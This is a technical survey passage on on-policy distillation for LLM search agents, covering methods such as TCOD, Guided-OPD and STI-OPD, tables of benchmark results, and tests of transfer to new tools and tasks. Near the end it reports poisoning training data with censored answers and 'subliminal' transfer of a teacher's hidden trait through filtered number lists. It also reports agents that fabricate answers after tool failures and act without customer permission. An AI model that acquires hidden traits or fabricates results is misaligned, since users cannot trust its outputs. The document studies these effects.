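In DAgger, the teacher has to supply a better action in every situation the student reaches. In on-policy distillation, it only has to score each token in the student's attempt.

In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher grades each step. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares this to a chess coach grading each of a beginner's moves. In the same analogy, reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, because the player learns who won but not which moves decided the game. Copying a teacher's traces is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. According to *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 all use some form of on-policy distillation.

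### How the scoring works

At each point in the student's trace, both models read the same preceding text and give a probability to every possible next token v. Training tries to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σᵥ p_S(v) log (p_S(v) / p_T(v))

Here p_S is the student's probability and p_T is the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. Liu, Kong and colleagues used the "forward" divergence for their separate thought and action losses, which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's.

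Weighting by the student's probability is convenient because the student's own writing is already a sample from p_S. For each token y that the student wrote, the software needs only the log-ratio

d = log (p_T(y) / p_S(y))

Training makes tokens with a positive d more probable and tokens with a negative d less probable. A mask excludes the evidence from the loss, as in supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose that at its first step on the lighthouse question, the student gives "search" a probability of 0.2 and "answer" 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.1. If the student writes "search", d is log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1, so training reinforces searching. If it writes "answer", d is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, so training discourages answering so soon. If both models give the remaining 0.3 to the same third token, the divergence at this step is about 0.6. Reinforcement learning with a reward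 only for the final answer would penalise every token in a failed attempt equally, including a sensible first search.

A weakness of this method is that the teacher scores only the tokens the student writes. If the student gives a good query a probability of one in a thousand, it will rarely write that query and so rarely get credit for it. The forward divergence, by contrast, penalizes the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher favours, whether or not the student writes it.

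Like the separate thought and action losses, on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, but for tokens that the student wrote. The two models usually need the same vocabulary. If one splits "Thornbury" into two tokens and the other into three, their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Most experiments therefore use a teacher and student from the same family.

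The student also has to keep running searches during training, and the teacher has to be available to score them. Developers can save money by scoring a fixed set of attempts once and storing the results, but the stored attempts are not updated as the student changes. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines this approach for search agents, finds limits to storing a single score per token, and trains the student on stored probability distributions instead.

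### Why the scores get worse over many turns

When the teacher grades the student's first query, its context contains only the question. By the sixth query, the context also includes the student's first five queries and their results. If those queries were about Thomas Hale, the railway engineer with no connection to the lighthouse, the teacher must score the next step of a search it would probably never have started. Its scores may be unreliable in such an unfamiliar situation. It may even give a high probability to another query about Hale because that continues the pattern.

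*TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) measured the problem in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The divergence between student and teacher rose from turn to turn within an attempt. For students with fewer than 3 billion parameters, it also rose during training, and their success rate fell to almost zero. One with 1.7 billion parameters ended up completing 0.3% of its tasks. Larger students learned, but their divergence over a whole attempt started at around 1,000 before settling at around 60.

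*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) reported a similar pattern using perplexity, which measures how improbable the student's text is under the teacher model. If the teacher typically gives the student's tokens a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and at one quarter it is 4. Perplexity rose with each turn and fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200.

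Neither measurement proves that the teacher's scores were wrong. A teacher should assign low probability to the student's text when the student makes bad choices, and Wang and colleagues accept that the rising divergence could come from either bad choices or unreliable scoring. A more direct test would let the teacher take over at different turns and measure how often it still completes the task. If it usually does, it can still handle those situations, and the low scores it gave the student are probably deserved.

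### Shorter attempts, borrowed turns and selective grading

Wang and colleagues' method, TCOD, starts with short attempts and lengthens them during training. In one version, the student starts by taking only the first turn, then the first two, and so on. In the other, the teacher's actions from a successful trace cover all but the last few turns, and the student finishes the attempt, taking over earlier as training continues. For the lighthouse question, the student might first receive the evidence naming Ada Thornbury and have to find only her home town. Because the early attempts are short, training took up to about 32% less time.

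Guided-OPD, from Li, Zheng and colleagues, has the teacher write all of the turns at the start of training, then reduces its share to zero over the first 80% of training. The student learns from its own turns through the reverse divergence and from the teacher's through the forward one, so that it also learns actions it would not have tried. With this schedule, a student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged a success rate of 19.9% across three kinds of task, compared with 16.1% for plain on-policy distillation. The gain depended on reducing the teacher's share. When the share stayed fixed at a quarter, a half or three quarters, the student scored 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8%, apparently because it never learned to manage without help.

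*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes how much each turn of the student's attempts counts in training, without changing the attempts themselves. The teacher reads a turn and its result, then decides whether to skip it, correct it weakly or correct it strongly, which gives a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. A failed tool call automatically gets a weight of 1. The method multiplies this weight by the teacher's confidence, which is the probability of the teacher's most likely token, averaged across positions. A weak correction from a teacher with a confidence of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4. The method then rescales the weights so that skipping turns doesn't shrink the overall training signal.

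STI-OPD, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, also uses teacher turns but chooses them according to how far the models disagree. The student proposes a turn, and the software computes r = p_T/p_S for each token in it. The teacher then replaces the turn with probability

α = s / (1 + s), where s is the average of r − 1 − log r

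When the models agree, r is 1, s is 0 and the student's turn is always kept. So the teacher intervenes less often as the student improves, without needing a fixed schedule.

This score measures how much the teacher and student disagree, not whether the student is wrong. In the earlier example, the token "answer" has an r of 0.2 and a score of 0.81, while "search", which the teacher prefers, has an r of 3 and a score of 0.90. Based on those tokens alone, the teacher would be slightly more likely to replace the better choice. This probably does little harm, since the teacher would usually search too, but the student loses a chance to continue from its own good decision.

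All four papers tested the same student, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, on ALFWorld. The table shows the share of tasks it completed:

| Source of the scores | Teacher's size | Plain on-policy distillation | TCOD | Guided-OPD | SAGE-OPD | STI-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 billion | 0.3% | 24.6% | | | |
| Li and colleagues | 30 billion | 23.6% | 27.9% | 32.9% | | |
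| Zhou and colleagues | 8 billion | 60.0% | 64.3% | | 64.3% | |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 billion | 41.7% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 45.4% | 66.0% |

(The last row averages the scores for six kinds of household task.)

Every team's own method came first or tied for first, and the teams disagree about the order of the others. Guided-OPD beats TCOD in the second row and loses to it in the fourth. The plain method's results range from 0.3% to 60.0%, a much wider spread than the gap between any two remedies, so the teacher and the training set-up may matter more than the remedy. The same student learned under the plain method in the other three papers, so the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw can be avoided without TCOD.

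As with copied traces, a stronger teacher does not always help. Wang and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter student improved at about the same rate with a general 30-billion-parameter teacher as with a 7-billion-parameter one trained on the task.

TCOD's students sometimes did better than their teacher. On 121 tasks that the teacher had failed in ten attempts, a 7-billion-parameter student succeeded 20.7% of the time, against 6.6% for the teacher when tested again. But Wang and colleagues chose those tasks because the teacher had failed them, which gives any other agent an advantage. The student trained with plain on-policy distillation also beat the teacher on these tasks, succeeding 13.2% of the time.

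### Do the remedies help with search?

Of these four papers, only *SAGE-OPD* includes search questions. Zhou and colleagues tested students on seven question sets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are average exact match:

| Training | 0.6-billion student | 1.7-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher traces | 11.1% | 20.1% |
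| Plain on-policy distillation | 25.5% | 30.1% |
| SAGE-OPD | 25.3% | 30.8% |
| (Teacher) | 35.9% | 35.9% |

Grading the student's own searches worked far better than copying the teacher's traces, but grading them selectively made almost no further difference. These questions usually need only a few searches, so the student has fewer chances to end up in unfamiliar situations than in a household task with up to 30 turns. Selective grading might matter more for research questions that take dozens of searches.

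*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) also tests search. Its method has the student continue from saved parts of the teacher's attempts, which avoids running whole new ones. It did better than plain on-policy distillation in mathematics, but only about as well when the student and teacher were close in ability.

### Grading first, rewards afterwards

A student that only learns to match its teacher rarely does much better than the teacher. *OPDSearch+* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses on-policy distillation to prepare the student for reinforcement learning. The student is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The teacher is the 14-billion-parameter version, which was trained to follow instructions in general but not to use this search tool.

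In the first stage, the student makes up to four searches per question in a copy of Wikipedia, and the teacher scores its attempts. Correct answers earn nothing at this stage. In the second stage the teacher is gone, and the student earns rewards mainly for exact-match answers. Ye and colleagues report average exact match over seven question sets:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher traces | 32.6% |
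| Reinforcement learning only | 35.2% |
| On-policy distillation only | 36.6% |
| Both at the same time | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 41.9% |
| On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 44.0% |
| (Teacher, without training) | 39.9% |

The gain over reinforcement learning alone came almost entirely from multi-hop questions, where the average rose from about 23% to 38%. On single-step questions it rose only from 51.4% to 52.0%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the teacher breaking questions into parts. A small model that gets a reward only at the end may seldom try a useful series of searches by chance. During distillation, the student stopped searching for the whole question and began to search for particular names. It also made fewer searches, 2.7 per question instead of 3.5.

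The paper claims that distillation lets the student reach a solution "that RL alone cannot reach", but the experiments show only that the paper's own run of reinforcement learning did not reach it. Other 3-billion-parameter models in the paper's comparison, trained by more elaborate reinforcement learning, scored between 39.6% and 42.1%. Most of the benefit of preparation came from fine-tuning on traces, which raised the final score by 6.6 points over reinforcement learning alone. On-policy distillation added another 2.2 points.

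Even the lead over earlier work is uncertain. GiGPO's 42.1% average depends on a score of 64.1% on Bamboogle, the smallest of the seven sets. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* lists GiGPO at 28.8% on Bamboogle and gives identical scores on the other six sets. The lower Bamboogle score would reduce GiGPO's average to 37.0%. The reported gains of 13.1% on HotpotQA and 8.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA are relative increases, equal to 5.3 and 3.3 percentage points.

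*RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also supports the two-stage approach, though on reasoning tasks without search. On-policy distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average only from 36.5% to 37.0%. After reinforcement learning, that student reached 59.2%, compared with 51.9% for an identical student that had skipped distillation. Testing the student only after distillation would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

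In that study, fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions instead lowered the final score to 47.5%. The different starting models could explain why fine-tuning helped in *OPDSearch+*. Dong and colleagues' student could already reason well, whereas Ye and colleagues began with a base model that still had to learn to use a search tool.

#### Which divergence to use

Ye and colleagues use an estimate of the forward divergence. They weight each token the student writes by r, capped at 10, so in the first-step example "search" has a weight of 3 and "answer" a weight of 0.2. They also tried four losses based on the reverse divergence or a mixture, with the other settings unchanged. Two broke down within about 20 training steps, a third deteriorated by about step 60, and the fourth was stable but scored lower. They acknowledge that tuning each loss separately might have prevented the failures.

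Li, Zheng and colleagues instead found that their students learned better from their own turns with the reverse divergence. Dong and colleagues' results suggest how both findings could be right. On tasks that combine images and text, the reverse divergence scored slightly higher than the forward divergence before reinforcement learning (60.7% against 60.2%) but lower afterwards (63.0% against 64.9%). The forward divergence leaves the student with a wider range of options, which may make it less accurate at first but give it more to try during reinforcement learning.

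### Scoring a query before seeing its results

Grading searches is also difficult because the teacher has to score each query before the results come back. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that searched in Japanese for information about free admission to the Towada Art Center. The student's query found the answer, but the teacher gave it a score of −1.54 because the teacher would have worded it differently, even though the teacher's own query found nothing useful.

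To measure how often this happens, they calculated how much each search result changed the teacher's probability for the correct answer. In 300 attempts by a 2-billion-parameter student, the teacher's score disagreed with the query's actual usefulness for 43.7% of the queries. Useful queries that the teacher penalized made up 19.8% of the total, and misleading queries that it rewarded made up 23.9%. Random scores would disagree about half the time, so the teacher was only slightly better than chance at predicting which queries would help. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a sensible query can return unhelpful results by chance.

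Plain on-policy distillation also weights turns badly, because every token counts equally and long turns therefore have the most influence. The first search accounted for 51.1% of the total change in the teacher's confidence but only 18.0% of the tokens, while the final answer made up 47.6% of them. Li, Feng and colleagues therefore gave more weight to turns that changed the teacher's confidence, and raised or lowered each query's score according to its results. This improved average accuracy on six sets of image-and-text questions by 3.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter student and 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter one.

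### When the teacher knows the answer

Li, Feng and colleagues train with the correct answer, which is privileged information because the student won't have it once deployed. Other methods put such facts directly into the teacher's context. The teacher can then be a frozen copy of the student that reads these facts and scores the student's attempts, so developers need no larger model and the teacher's and student's vocabularies always match. Wu and colleagues point out that suitable facts are harder to find for open-ended research, because such tasks have no reference solution to show the teacher.

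A well-informed teacher can also undervalue searching. If its context already names Ada Thornbury as the designer, it will rate writing her name above searching for it, even though the student could only guess the name.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 698 searches from HotpotQA training questions. The teacher, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored each search with and without the relevant fact in its context. To measure whether each search was useful, the researchers had the student finish the attempt 16 times with the search results intact and 16 times with the supporting text blanked out. For 396 of the searches, the student answered correctly more often with the results intact. Adding the fact lowered the teacher's score for 251 of those 396 searches (63%).

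The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Only 171 of the 396 searches passed a stricter test, which required the score to fall by more than 0.01 per token, meaning that a typical token became about 1% less probable. The score had to fall by more than this with either of two wordings of the fact, and also in comparison with unrelated text of the same length.

#### Two views of the same search

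Sun and colleagues propose a remedy, ISA-Distill, that scores each search from two points of view. In the fact-use view, the teacher gets the missing fact and an instruction to use it. In the evidence-seeking view, the teacher gets only the question that the fact would answer, such as who designed the lighthouse, and an instruction to look for evidence.

The balance depends on whether the student already knows the fact. As in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, the software uses the student's confidence in its own answers to estimate k, the probability that it is right without searching. The combined score is

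c = k z_K + (1 − k) z_S

where z_K is the score from the fact-use view and z_S the score from the evidence-seeking view, both between −1 and 1. Suppose a search for the designer scores −0.8 in the fact-use view and +0.6 in the evidence-seeking view. If the student probably doesn't know the designer (k = 0.1), c is +0.46 and the search gets extra credit. If it probably does (k = 0.9), c is −0.66 and the search loses some.

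The teacher's influence is limited because training still relies mainly on reinforcement learning based on the final answer, and c can raise or lower a token's credit by at most 20%. So a search in a successful attempt always earns some credit, even if both views count against it. ISA-Distill is therefore reinforcement learning with advice from a teacher, rather than on-policy distillation in the strict sense.

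On seven question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ISA-Distill averaged 48.0% exact match, against 47.6% for the best rival, SD-Search. The differences on some individual sets were larger. ISA-Distill led by 5.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but trailed by 4.0 on Bamboogle, where 4 points is five questions. Leaving out Bamboogle widens the average lead to about 1.1 points. At 3 billion parameters, ISA-Distill averaged 43.9% and SD-Search 42.7%.

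Sun and colleagues also trained 3-billion-parameter models with different combinations of the two views:

| Feedback | Average score | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-use view only | 41.2% | 1.92 |
| Evidence-seeking view only | 43.3% | 2.97 |
| Fixed mixture, 20% fact-use | 41.3% | 2.13 |
| ISA-Distill | 43.9% | 2.22 |

Encouraging the model to look for evidence every time was nearly as accurate as the full method, which fits the results of the Always-Search Policy. But that model used almost all of its three allowed searches, so estimating what the student knows mainly saved about a quarter of the searches. The poor result for the fixed mixture is odd, since ISA-Distill gave the fact-use view an average weight of 16%. This suggests that the weight has to suit each search, although random variation between training runs could also explain some of the gap.

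The teacher in all these experiments is the student's own model with added facts, so they do not test the remedy with a larger teacher. Without one, ISA-Distill still reached 43.9%, almost the same as the 44.0% that Ye and colleagues' student reached with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, though the two students started from different versions of Qwen2.5.

A larger teacher could also undervalue searches because of facts stored in its own weights. ISA-Distill can hide a fact only by leaving it out of the text it adds to the teacher's context, so it can't hide the lighthouse designer's name if the teacher learned it in training. Developers could try prompting such a teacher to score each search as if it had no knowledge of its own, but the stored facts may still affect the probabilities it assigns.

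## Do the learned habits carry over to other tasks and tools?

A student in use will meet situations that its training traces did not cover. The question may be new, such as who designed a different lighthouse. The search engine or document collection may be new, as when a student trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia moves to the live web. Or the missing fact may have to come from somewhere other than a search tool. If a user asks where "the lighthouse designer" grew up without naming a lighthouse, only the user can say which lighthouse they mean.

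Most published tests change only the questions. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained on HotpotQA and a set of single-step questions, and counted 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle as out-of-domain. Kang and colleagues used the same three for their out-of-domain factual tests. *R1-Searcher* (2025) included 2WikiMultiHopQA in its training data, so there it counts as in-domain. The answers in all of these sets are short facts that Wikipedia mostly contains. A good score on them shows that a student has not just memorized its training questions, but gives little evidence of how it would do with other tools or tasks.

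Learned search habits can carry over poorly even when only the difficulty changes. In *InfoAgent* (2025), students trained on traces with fewer than 10 tool calls searched too little on hard questions. Those trained on longer traces were more accurate but often filled their context window.

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, covers a wider range of questions. It used reinforcement learning to train an agent on two kinds of task: finding the one thing that fits many clues, and writing reports from biomedical papers. The agent also improved on four other kinds of task, including calculations from financial reports and searches of internal company notes. The document collections differed, but the agent used the same kind of search tool throughout.

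### A different search engine or collection

Jin and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different search tools, then tested each copy with all three tools and with Google. BM25 matches keywords, while E5 compares the meanings of queries and passages, either exactly or by a faster approximation. The table gives exact match on Bamboogle:

| Tool in training | Tested with BM25 | Tested with approximate E5 | Tested with exact E5 | Tested with Google |
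|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 28.0% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Approximate E5 | 24.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 52.8% |
| Exact E5 | 31.2% | 40.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

All three copies did best with Google, which none had used in training. With Google, they differed by only 6.4 points, or eight questions, so the tool they were using mattered more than the tool they had trained with. But a fourth copy, trained with a tool that returned random passages, soon stopped searching.

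Those agents learned by reinforcement learning. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for distillation. The team had the teacher gpt-oss-120b search 15 million stored documents, then fine-tuned a student on about 55,000 traces with correct answers. The paper describes a search tool that compares meanings, whereas NVIDIA's account describes the BM25 formula. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose fixed collection was new to the student, the student scored 54.8%, against 20.8% for the comparison model without this training. On BrowseComp with live web search, it scored 26.3% against 10.6%. The gain in points was about half as large on the live web, but both scores were about two and a half times the comparison model's. The student's habits may therefore have carried over almost completely, with the lower score on the live web simply reflecting a harder task.

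Other gains shrink more. The training method in *CuSearch* (2026) beat its baseline by 11.8 points with a simulated search engine but by only 5.1 with a real one. *SAGE* (2026) trained agents on its own questions with a Wikipedia search tool. When tested on GAIA with Google, they did better than agents trained on earlier question sets. But on the hardest questions, the 3-billion-parameter agent scored about 1% whichever training set it had used.

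Training with a faulty document collection can also create bad habits that persist when the collection improves. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. One agent still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once during reinforcement learning, presumably often from memory, and was rewarded for doing so. Adding the missing documents before training raised scores on the same tests by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training methods. When the researchers instead removed the unanswerable questions, the choice of collection changed scores by about one point at most. Outcome filtering would likewise keep a teacher's correct guesses on questions whose supporting documents are missing.

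"Searching Wikipedia" can mean different things. *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) notes that many papers do not say which copy they used, how they cleaned it or how the tool displays its results. One common version leaves out tables, lists and infoboxes, the panels of facts beside many articles. If the Marrick Point designer's name appeared only in an infobox, no query would find it in that version.

### When the tool's name, format or replies change

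Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on simulated map queries and calculations. They trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model until both did well, then changed the tools.

Both copies still worked when the researchers renamed a field in the tool call or returned results as a table instead of structured data. The fine-tuned copy did much worse when the tools' names or purposes changed. It kept calling a tool with a familiar name even when the description now forbade its use. If a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and had a named replacement, the copy trained by reinforcement learning switched, while the fine-tuned copy often continued as though the call had succeeded. When a necessary tool broke, neither copy reliably reported that it could not do the task. The fine-tuned copy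 ignored the error, and the other acknowledged it but made up an answer.

Lv and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned copy's behaviour to its training traces, in which every action succeeds, so the student has little reason to check the result. They therefore used a training set in which 30% of the traces were altered. Some had reworded tool names, some had unexpected replies followed by a correction, and some had fatal errors followed by a refusal. The loss of accuracy fell from 50.4 points to 4.1 on the forbidden-tool test and from 45.3 to 5.3 on the obsolete-tool test. The share of impossible tasks the student refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Each kind of alteration mainly corrected the fault it targeted. Training with the fatal errors alone taught the student to refuse but left it poor at the other tests, so developers may need to anticipate the changes a student will meet. For a search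 student, these could include an empty results page or a search service that has moved.

The format of tool calls also affects training. Zhao and colleagues trained two models with four methods each, comparing the call format the models already knew with an unfamiliar one. The familiar format scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 7 points. They used the same format for training and testing, so the results show the effect of learning a new format, not of switching formats after training.

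Two studies outside search changed the harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. In *Harness-S* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter agent scored lower in two unfamiliar harnesses than in its own, but it kept its lead there over agents trained by other methods. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training in many harnesses strengthens skills such as reading results and recovering from errors.

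### When the information has to come from a person

The most detailed study of transfer between different kinds of task is *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* by Kong, Li and colleagues (November 2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student by on-policy distillation in four domains: mathematics without tools, mathematics with a Python tool, the ALFWorld household game, and customer service. The customer-service tasks come from τ²-bench, which simulates an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent finds some facts in account records and has to ask a simulated customer for others.

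The researchers trained separate copies of the student, then tested each in all four domains:

| Training | Mathematics, no tool | Mathematics, code tool | Household tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 16.7% | 12.9% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics, no tool | 41.3% | 38.0% | 21.4% | 42.5% |
| Mathematics, code tool | 44.4% | 52.4% | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| Household tasks | 41.7% | 38.3% | 85.5% | 6.6% |
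| Customer service | 36.7% | 26.2% | 22.9% | 61.1% |
| Household tasks and code tool | 46.7% | 49.8% | 83.2% | 34.0% |
| Household tasks and customer service | 36.7% | 33.8% | 83.4% | 68.9% |

Training with the code tool raised the student's success rate on household tasks from 12.9% to 40.2%. The student took more actions per task but repeated its previous action 0.7% of the time, down from 4.5%. In one task, which was to put a bowl on a coffee table, the untrained student stopped after searching some empty drawers. The trained student went on to the dining tables and found the bowl. When its first attempt to put the bowl down did nothing, it walked to the coffee table and tried again. In the shop tasks, it looked up all the necessary records in 67.5% of attempts, up from 54.5%. Running code probably gave it practice in reading a result and adjusting. The code teacher's own training had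 penalized repeated text, which may also have reduced the repetition.

Training on household tasks cut the student's success rate on customer-service tasks from 41.5% to 6.6%. The student began asking the customer for a missing fact and calling a tool in the same turn, without waiting for the reply. It did this in 94.3% of the turns in which it asked for something, up from 0.04% before training. The customer never sees these questions, because the software does not deliver text that comes with a tool call. In one example, the student asked for a user ID and immediately looked up "sara_doe_496", a sample ID from the tool's instructions. The lookup found no such user. In 55.8% of attempts, at least one call depended on information or permission that the customer had not yet given.

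The household teacher combined a request with a call in only 0.67% of such turns, and it completed 46.0% of the customer-service tasks, so the student did not learn the habit by copying how its teacher treats customers. The student more likely learned it from the household game, where it has to act on every turn and every new fact comes from the game. The teacher could wait for an answer when necessary, but it scored only household attempts, so it had no chance to teach the student to wait.

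Some of the apparent gains in the table are misleading too. The untrained student did much worse at mathematics with the code tool than without it. After training on household tasks or tool-free mathematics, its score with the tool available rose to about 38%, largely because it used the tool far less. The share of attempts with a tool call fell from 70.4% to 11.5% and 14.4% respectively. A search student could similarly score better on a new task by searching less, without having learned to search well.

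### A remedy and its cost

Adding customer-service tasks with their own teacher restored customer-service performance and lowered household-task performance by only 2 points, but a developer can do this only for tasks known in advance. Adding the code tool instead brought customer-service success back to just 34.0%.

Kong and colleagues therefore looked for a remedy that needs only the household tasks. Their method compares the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning on those tasks. For each token y that the student writes, it calculates

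Δ = log (p_after(y) / p_before(y))

where p_after and p_before are the probabilities that the two versions of the teacher give to the token. A strongly negative Δ marks something that specialized training taught the teacher to avoid. The method leaves the 5% of tokens with the lowest Δ out of the loss and trains on the rest as usual.

After 20 training updates, this student completed 29.9% of customer-service tasks, compared with 11.5% for one trained on every token. The share of requests that came with a tool call fell from 97.1% to 24.3%. Leaving out a random 5% of tokens did not prevent the damage. The tokens this student skipped carried about 41% of the total correction from the teacher, so the method might have worked simply by weakening the training. But a different selection rule that removed a similar amount left customer-service success at 5.9%, which makes that explanation less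 likely.

The remedy slowed learning on the household tasks. The student reached 76.6%, while students trained with other selection rules reached up to 85.9% in the same number of updates. The remedy also left the student's customer-service score well below the untrained student's 41.5%. The method requires a copy of the teacher from before its specialized training, which developers who use another company's model may not have.

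### What follows for search agents

None of the four domains is web search, and all the students started from the same model. But search traces resemble the household game in that every new fact comes from a tool and no user answers the agent's questions. A student trained only on such traces might ask "Which lighthouse do you mean?" and search for Marrick Point in the same turn. Developers could check for this by removing an essential name from some test questions and seeing whether the student waits for a reply. They could also add training traces in which the teacher asks the user a question and stops.

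Search training can also affect abilities that do not involve searching. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*, reinforcement learning on search alone improved search but lowered most scores on general tests, particularly in mathematics, science and logic. The mathematics check in *Explore Before Committing* suggests a similar effect. *Iris*, however, reports that behaviour learned from search seems useful wherever an agent has to act on incomplete information. These findings are compatible, since a student could become a better agent in general while getting worse at problems it has to solve by reasoning alone.

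### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than copying?

A common summary of earlier research is that supervised fine-tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. *R1-Searcher* compares the two on search, counting an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer:

| Model and training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 65.4% | 63.6% | 52.8% |
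| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 49.5% | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 59.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 47.0% | 51.0% | 46.6% |

Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning in every comparison, but its lead was smallest on the out-of-domain test, the opposite of what the summary predicts. The training data were also unequal. Fine-tuning used 4,768 traces from a 7-billion-parameter model rather than a strong teacher, while reinforcement learning used about 130,000 of the student's own attempts.

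*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training models on mathematics problems, not search, and testing them on 12 other kinds of reasoning task as well. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but not on the other tasks. When the amounts of data were equal, at about 138,000 attempts including 98,000 wrong ones, fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning on both mathematics and the other tasks. The larger set contained more of the rarer solution methods, which Hou and colleagues think helped the models generalize.

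Part of the original gap may have come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, a model fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below random guessing, probably because it did not give its answers in the form the test expected.

Zhou and colleagues report that OffSeeker, which never trained on live searches, matches agents of up to 30 billion parameters that were trained by reinforcement learning with live search. But those agents' training data also differed from OffSeeker's, so the result shows only that copying can be competitive.

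In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), an agent trained with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning beforehand, eventually stopped calling the search tool and answered from memory. The choice of reward may matter too. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) found that agents rewarded only for final answers did worse on out-of-domain questions than agents given feedback on each search step. But Zhao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for step-by-step rewards with other conditions held equal.

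In Hou and colleagues' best result, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on the unfamiliar tasks, but 90% of the fine-tuning data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. A student can therefore gain some of the benefits of reinforcement learning by copying a model trained that way.

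## Can a teacher's unwanted behaviour pass to the student?

The student that called tools without waiting for the customer's reply had a habit its teacher hardly ever showed. Students can also acquire faults that their teachers do have. In visible inheritance, the student copies behaviour that appears in the traces. Inheritance is hidden when the student acquires the behaviour even after the developer has removed every visible instance from the traces.

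### Copying what the traces show

A student can learn unwanted behaviour by imitating visible examples of it in its training data, sometimes from very few. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of political censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, mixed censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples. With 30 censored answers added, a 7-billion-parameter student censored 95.5% of its answers to 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only ten added, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal. The student's scores in mathematics and science changed little, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

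Agents also copy how their teachers work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter software-repair agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used every kind of action the teacher used, but relied more heavily on a few of them. In search, Kang and colleagues' first-thought prefix passed on the shortcut of stating a fact from memory instead of looking it up. A developer can at least look for such faults in the traces.

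### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described how a student can inherit a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention it, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. The student trains on the remaining replies without seeing the instruction, and afterwards it often names the cat as its favourite animal.

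Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights, θ. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights have changed slightly to θ + δ. On any input, its output then differs from the original model's by about Jδ, where J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's own change is

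δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

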